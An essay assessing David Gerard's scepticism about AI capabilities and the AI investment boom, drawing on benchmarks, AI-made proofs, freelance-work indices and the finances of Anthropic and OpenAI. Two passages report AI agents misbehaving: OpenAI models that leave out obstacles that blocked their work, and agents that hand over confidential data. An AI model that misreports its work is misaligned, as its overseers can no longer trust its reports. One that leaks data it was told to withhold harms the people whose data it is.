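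Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It completed 58% of single-turn tasks and 30% of multi-turn ones at the company that sold to consumers, and 54% and 35% at the company that sold to other businesses. In nine of the 20 failures that Huang and colleagues examined, it hadn't collected all the information it needed. The models also almost never refused to hand over confidential data. Even when explicitly instructed to refuse, Gemini did so only about a quarter of the time, and it completed fewer of its ordinary tasks than before.

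The headline was fair advice in June 2025 for a company thinking of letting such an agent deal with customers alone. But Gemini completed 83% to 90% of single-turn tasks that only required it to follow set rules, so some of the work was already suitable for automation. Its score at the consumer company was double that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched only ten months before Gemini. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in a simple standard set-up, but not Agentforce, the agent product Salesforce sells.

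### What is wrong with benchmarks?

One good reason to distrust benchmarks is that the answers can leak into the training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025. Perhaps the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

"Self-promoting" is a fair word for how some companies report their results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish only its best score, which may be partly due to luck.

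High benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work.

So a buyer should be wary of any score in a launch announcement. But to dismiss the progress itself, Gerard would also have to address evidence that doesn't have these problems.

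### Open problems and paid work

An open problem in mathematics has no published answer that could leak into a model's training data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

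On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction.

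A day earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

These results are very hard to square with the idea that models fail at anything outside their training.

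Nobody had written these proofs down before, and Lean rejects arguments that merely sound right. One can still refuse to call the process reasoning, but then saying that the models can't reason no longer helps predict what they can't do.

Like Gerard's stories of failure, though, the proofs don't show how often these systems are right. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because a computer can check the answers during training and afterwards.

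The Remote Labor Index is a more useful measure of how often agents succeed at ordinary work. For *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Reviewers judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which came close to proving Gerard's point about agents. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

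With a score of 41.3%, the agent still falls short of the professional on almost six projects in ten. A client can't know in advance which ones, so someone competent has to inspect all the work and redo or repair much of it. The index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, and the agents in CRMArena-Pro did worst when they had to ask for information. Agents may also succeed more often on smaller jobs, so 41.3% of projects may not equal 41.3% of freelancers' hours or income.

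An agent's work is harder to inspect when the agent leaves out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

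This is good recent evidence for Gerard's worry about plausible output. If an agent can't find the sales figures and writes the report anyway, the report may look finished, and the reader can't catch the problem by looking up a fake citation. The evidence also supports his mockery of the promise that the next version will fix things, because the newer version did worse on these two tests.

### Is AGI near?

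Castor and Gerard doubted in 2023 that AGI was near, and if "near" meant two or three years, they were right. In late 2026 the best agent still falls short on most of the freelance projects in the index. Their reason has held up less well than their forecast, because models that grew out of "autocomplete" now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Whether AGI is near now is a separate question, and well-informed people disagree about it. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has progressed so quickly in mathematics.

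Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts are of different things, and automating all work may take much longer than matching experts. The rest of the gap probably depends on whether progress in mathematics will carry over to work where checking an answer is slow or expensive. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is some evidence that it will, but that is one index, and the best agent still fails most of its projects.

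Erdil expects a much longer wait for AGI than Patel does, but also put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil's timeline therefore supports Gerard less than it seems to, since flatly stating that AGI is not near would express more confidence than Erdil has.

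## Is generative AI a financial bubble, and have his forecasts held up?

Gerard's financial argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. It concerns who pays for the models and who ends up holding the shares. Pieced together from his posts and interviews since 2023, it has five steps:

1. After crypto crashed in 2022, investors needed a new story.
2. They can get their money back only by selling to a later buyer.
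3. Customers gain too little from AI to pay what it really costs.
4. Suppliers hide the shortfall by funding their own customers.
5. The crash will spread well beyond AI.

Readers can now check much of this against company accounts. The bubble claim raises three separate questions: whether the companies can become profitable, whether their shares are overpriced, and when a crash would come. A profitable company can still be overpriced, and its shares can stay overpriced for years.

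### The later buyer

In July 2026 Gerard said on the podcast behind The Tech Report's *The rising cost of AI is reaching tipping point* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to survive until they could sell shares to the public. According to 1/200's summary of his September interview, the "grifters" were prolonging the scam to unload worthless equity before the bubble burst.

Anthropic went public in November. It priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, though other reports put it above $100 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors.

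Later buyers do exist, and some are members of the public, much as Gerard expected. But the early backers of Google and Amazon also sold to later buyers. Whether Anthropic's new shareholders overpaid depends on what the company can earn.

### Do customers pay the full cost?

Gerard told The Tech Report that OpenAI and Anthropic had always sold below cost, and that Sam Altman chose ChatGPT's price of $20 a month because it sounded good. His "finger in the air guess" was that the real cost is about ten times the price. He also mentioned people who rent their own servers to run open models and pay about 40 times as much as a subscriber. That comparison is weak because a firm that rents a server for a few staff pays for idle time, while OpenAI spreads its servers over a huge number of users.

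Anthropic's filing of 26 October is much better evidence. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $11.6 billion and its computing costs were $5.6 billion. If Gerard's guess were right for Anthropic, those costs would have been around $116 billion. Some heavy users on flat subscriptions may still cost the company more than they pay, but its customers as a whole now pay more than it spends on computing.

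*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a headline number from the filing that looks far worse, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of that loss is an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company.

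OpenAI is in a very different position. The table combines Tully's figures with those in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times* and other reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $10bn (Q3 2026) | $11.6bn (Q2 2026) |
| Operating loss, Q3 2026 | $13.5bn | $0.57bn |
| Cash flow | −$45bn (expected for 2026) | +$3.45bn (first half of 2026) |
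| Valuation | $1.25tn (sought) | $1.4tn (market price) |

OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 is about 80% above its forecast. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to about $105 billion. The revenue forecast looks optimistic, since annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

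OpenAI was already losing money in 2025. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer whom Gerard often recommends, obtained audited documents for that year. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put the loss at about $38.5 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* put it at $21 billion, which is the $34 billion of spending minus the $13 billion of revenue. The other $17.5 billion or so presumably comes from items outside day-to-day business, like Anthropic's notes.

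In July Gerard said of AI that "there's no version that does not hemorrhage money". OpenAI fits that description, but Anthropic did not in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's position could still get worse. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and must pay about 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

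### Do people want the products?

In 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote, "End users don't actually want AI-based products". They cited a 10% fall in visits to ChatGPT's website that June and Microsoft's failure to win search users with a chatbot. As a forecast, this was badly wrong. In *AI is probably not a bubble*, Wildeford counts more than a billion free users for OpenAI alone. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 about a year later. Gerard has softened his view, saying in July that chatbots sell convenience, "an actual thing", for jobs such as translating or transcribing.

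Customers who want an AI product may still not gain enough from it to justify paying full price, and Gerard has better evidence on this point. On 15 September 2025 he ran the headline "UK government productivity not enhanced by Copilot AI". He was reporting on a trial in which the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave about 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, in late 2024. Most users liked it, and they summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. But their Excel work was slower and less accurate, and the evaluators found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

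Other departments reported better results. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants, staff estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions estimated 19 minutes, in an evaluation that Gerard listed among his sources in February 2026. If the lower estimate is right, the time saved is worth about £130 a month at £20 an hour, several times Microsoft's list price of $30. Copilot would not be worth buying at ten times that price.

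Gerard also told The Tech Report that one study had found programmers 19% slower with AI and that nobody had done another. But METR, which ran that study in early 2025, ran a second one. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first study were now about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to do tasks without AI.

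Productivity gains from AI are hard to find in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of them "debatable and not large". This weakens the argument that a coming productivity boom justifies the spending, though statistics often lag behind a new technology.

### Falling costs

Gerard expects the cost of running the models to stay high. But the research group Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

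He would reply that nobody wants last year's quality, so customers keep buying more computation to get better answers and their bills don't fall. He's partly right, and several companies now limit how much AI their staff can use.

Falling costs also help competitors, as David Rosenthal, a computer scientist and early Nvidia employee, points out in *Portents Of Doom* (2026). He quotes prices for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens: $35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $30 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $5.22 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a nearly comparable Chinese model. If costs fall 13-fold and a price war cuts prices by the same factor, customers get the whole benefit. Anthropic's recent margins suggest that this hasn't happened yet at the top of the market, where businesses still pay extra for the best model.

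### What the data centres must earn

Even if Anthropic's customers cover its computing bill, its cloud providers may be charging too little. Gerard could argue that the subsidy remains but now comes from them.

Rosenthal quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, as expecting the five largest of these companies to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in spending by America's biggest tech firms by 2030. Most of the large cloud companies now spend more on long-lived assets (capital expenditure) than they generate in cash, and they borrow the difference. Much of this spending goes to Nvidia, whose quarterly sales more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

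A rough calculation shows how much customers would eventually have to pay. Rosenthal cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years and assigns about 60% of it, $3 trillion, to hardware. If all that hardware is in use at once and lasts five years, its owners must recover $600 billion a year, before paying for buildings, electricity or interest. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. If that is typical, AI companies need revenue of $600 billion ÷ 0.48, or $1.25 trillion, a year. If the chips last only three years, they need about $2.1 trillion a year.

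Published estimates vary as widely. J.P. Morgan's analysts put the revenue needed at $650 billion a year, and Bain's consultants put it at $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in just under $100 billion a year. Google, Meta and Microsoft will also earn something from AI in their own products, and companies can cancel a good part of the $5 trillion if sales disappoint. Still, revenue has to grow several-fold on the most optimistic estimate and about twentyfold on the most pessimistic before the hardware wears out.

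Gerard thinks developers are building data centres first and looking for customers afterwards. He gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built more capacity than its chatbot Grok needed and rents some to Anthropic. But that deal is evidence that demand is weak for Grok and strong for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He also said that sites billed as gigawatt data centres had switched on "maybe a few tens of megawatts, if that". Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimated that the largest, Colossus 2, had a capacity of 946 megawatts.

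There are newer signs of spare capacity. A December headline from The Information, which also published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), mentioned unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, it will support Gerard's view of the building boom far better than the xAI example does.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia puts $10 billion into an AI company, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the company, but no outside customer has paid anything. The real chains are longer. In one that Wildeford describes, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia.

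Gerard's best reporting on this question shows that companies had announced far more money for OpenAI than they had paid. On 3 March 2026 he headlined an item "OpenAI's '$110b' funding round: $25b and some promises", and cited a report that Amazon's $50 billion share could depend on a stock market listing or on AGI. A month earlier he had reported that a planned $100 billion deal between OpenAI and Nvidia was off.

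Wildeford compares the practice to a car maker lending customers the money to buy its cars, which works as long as they repay the loans. That is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but the cloud companies depend on two customers rather than a car maker's thousands. Rosenthal quotes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2.1 trillion in orders on the books of Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. If OpenAI can't pay, its suppliers lose both the money it owes them and the future sales that investors have priced into their shares.

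### How far would a crash spread?

In April 2024 Gerard wrote that AI stocks were holding up the S&P 500 index, so tech would crash when the bubble popped and crypto would follow. By September 2026 he expected something worse than a recession.

Debt is the most likely way for losses from an AI bust to spread to the public. On 26 February 2026, Gerard ran an item headed "Blue Owl won't give your money back. This is fine." Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that raises money for private loans and is Meta's partner in a huge data centre called Hyperion, had stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of its funds. This shows how ordinary savers can end up exposed to data-centre lending, though it isn't enough to show that the loans have gone bad, because a fund can run short of cash whenever too many people want to leave at once. Rosenthal cites a figure that AI now accounts for nearly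 half of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt.

Furman's estimates suggest that a halt in construction would do less damage by itself. He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the figure is about 0.6%. Gerard's prediction of something worse than a recession therefore depends on a chain of lenders failing, and he hasn't shown that a halt would cause this.

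### A bubble in something useful

Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, made the best case against Gerard in late 2025. He argued that AI companies have real revenue and that, apart from their infrastructure spending, they don't lose money on each sale as Pets.com and other dot-com failures did. He added that new data centres fill up as soon as they open, and that a company that automated much of the economy could earn far more than any railway did. He also complained that many critics liken AI to crypto and call it a grift without evidence, which is a fair criticism of Gerard's early posts.

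Part of this case has weakened. Wildeford was reassured that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon could pay for their data centres without borrowing, but a year later most of the big cloud companies spend more cash than they generate.

He also explains how a bubble can form around a technology that works. Britain's first railways made excellent profits, so between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised over 8,000 miles of new line. Rival companies built parallel routes, each expecting to win most of the traffic. The crash of 1847 ruined thousands of investors, but the trains kept running. Telecom companies made the same mistake with optical fibre around 2000. A data centre that costs $10 billion and earns $6 billion over its life may be useful to its customers, but its owners still lose $4 billion.

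Gerard usually ties his financial case to his claim that the product doesn't work, as does the economist Servaas Storm. *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (Storm, 2025) argued in September 2025 that LLMs had peaked and that the bubble was therefore "about to burst". The models have since improved enormously, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show, and the bubble, if it is one, has outlasted his forecast by more than a year. Rosenthal's case is stronger because cheap competitors and heavy debts can ruin investors however good the models become.

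### Are prices too high?

Anthropic's market value is about 30 times its annualised second-quarter revenue, and OpenAI is seeking a valuation of about 25 times its own. These valuations make sense only if revenue and profit margins both grow a great deal. Investors seem to doubt that OpenAI's will, since the company has had to give them more time to commit to a $20 billion funding round.

For the wider market, Rosenthal cites the ratio of share prices to average earnings over ten years. It stood at 41 for the S&P 500 in mid-2026, compared with 32.6 in 1929 and 44.2 in 2000, which is a real warning. He then quotes an adjusted figure of 67.6, arguing that current earnings are inflated, and raises it to 75.7 because paper gains added 12% to earnings in one quarter. The last step is a mistake because one quarter is a fortieth of the ten-year average, so it should barely change the ratio.

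The Nasdaq lost 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since 2020, and the narrower Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its recent high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Doubts about AI profits were one cause, but others had little to do with Gerard's argument. These included rising interest rates, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and midterm votes for limits on data centres, the last reported in Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100 was 13% below its October peak but still up 7% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Tech shares fell again on 4 December. The correction is sharp, but so far it is much smaller than the 78% drop after the dot-com boom.

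### His forecasts

| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Enough money for "another couple of years" | Right as a minimum, failed as an end date |
| April 2024 | Three more quarters (Zitron's estimate, which Gerard said gossip supported) | Failed |
| August 2025 | The bubble lasts until 2027 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | It goes down "sometime next year" | Not yet due |
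| September 2026 | It must burst at some point | Untestable |

The two forecasts from April 2024 appeared a few lines apart and are hard to reconcile. Gerard first estimated how long venture capital could keep the hype going, then wrote that in AI "the money and the patience are running out". He may have meant that investors had the cash for two years and the patience for nine months. A reader who sold AI shares at the end of 2024 because of that gossip would have missed a very large rise.

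Gerard's August 2025 forecast is only a headline, but it agrees with what he said in July 2026, so he has at least kept to one date for a year. He called the July version "very squishy" and said he will call it the end when the subsidies run out. That test is flawed because subsidies also end when a company starts to cover its costs, so Anthropic becoming profitable could count as the end of the bubble.

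Wildeford's forecast is easier to score. He gave a 30% chance that AI-heavy stocks would fall by more than 20% in an AI-driven correction within three years. Nvidia fell 23% in one week of November, so about a year after the forecast, the event has arguably already happened. One result can't show that 30% was too low, but it suggests that the risk Gerard keeps pointing to was real, even though his early dates for it were wrong.
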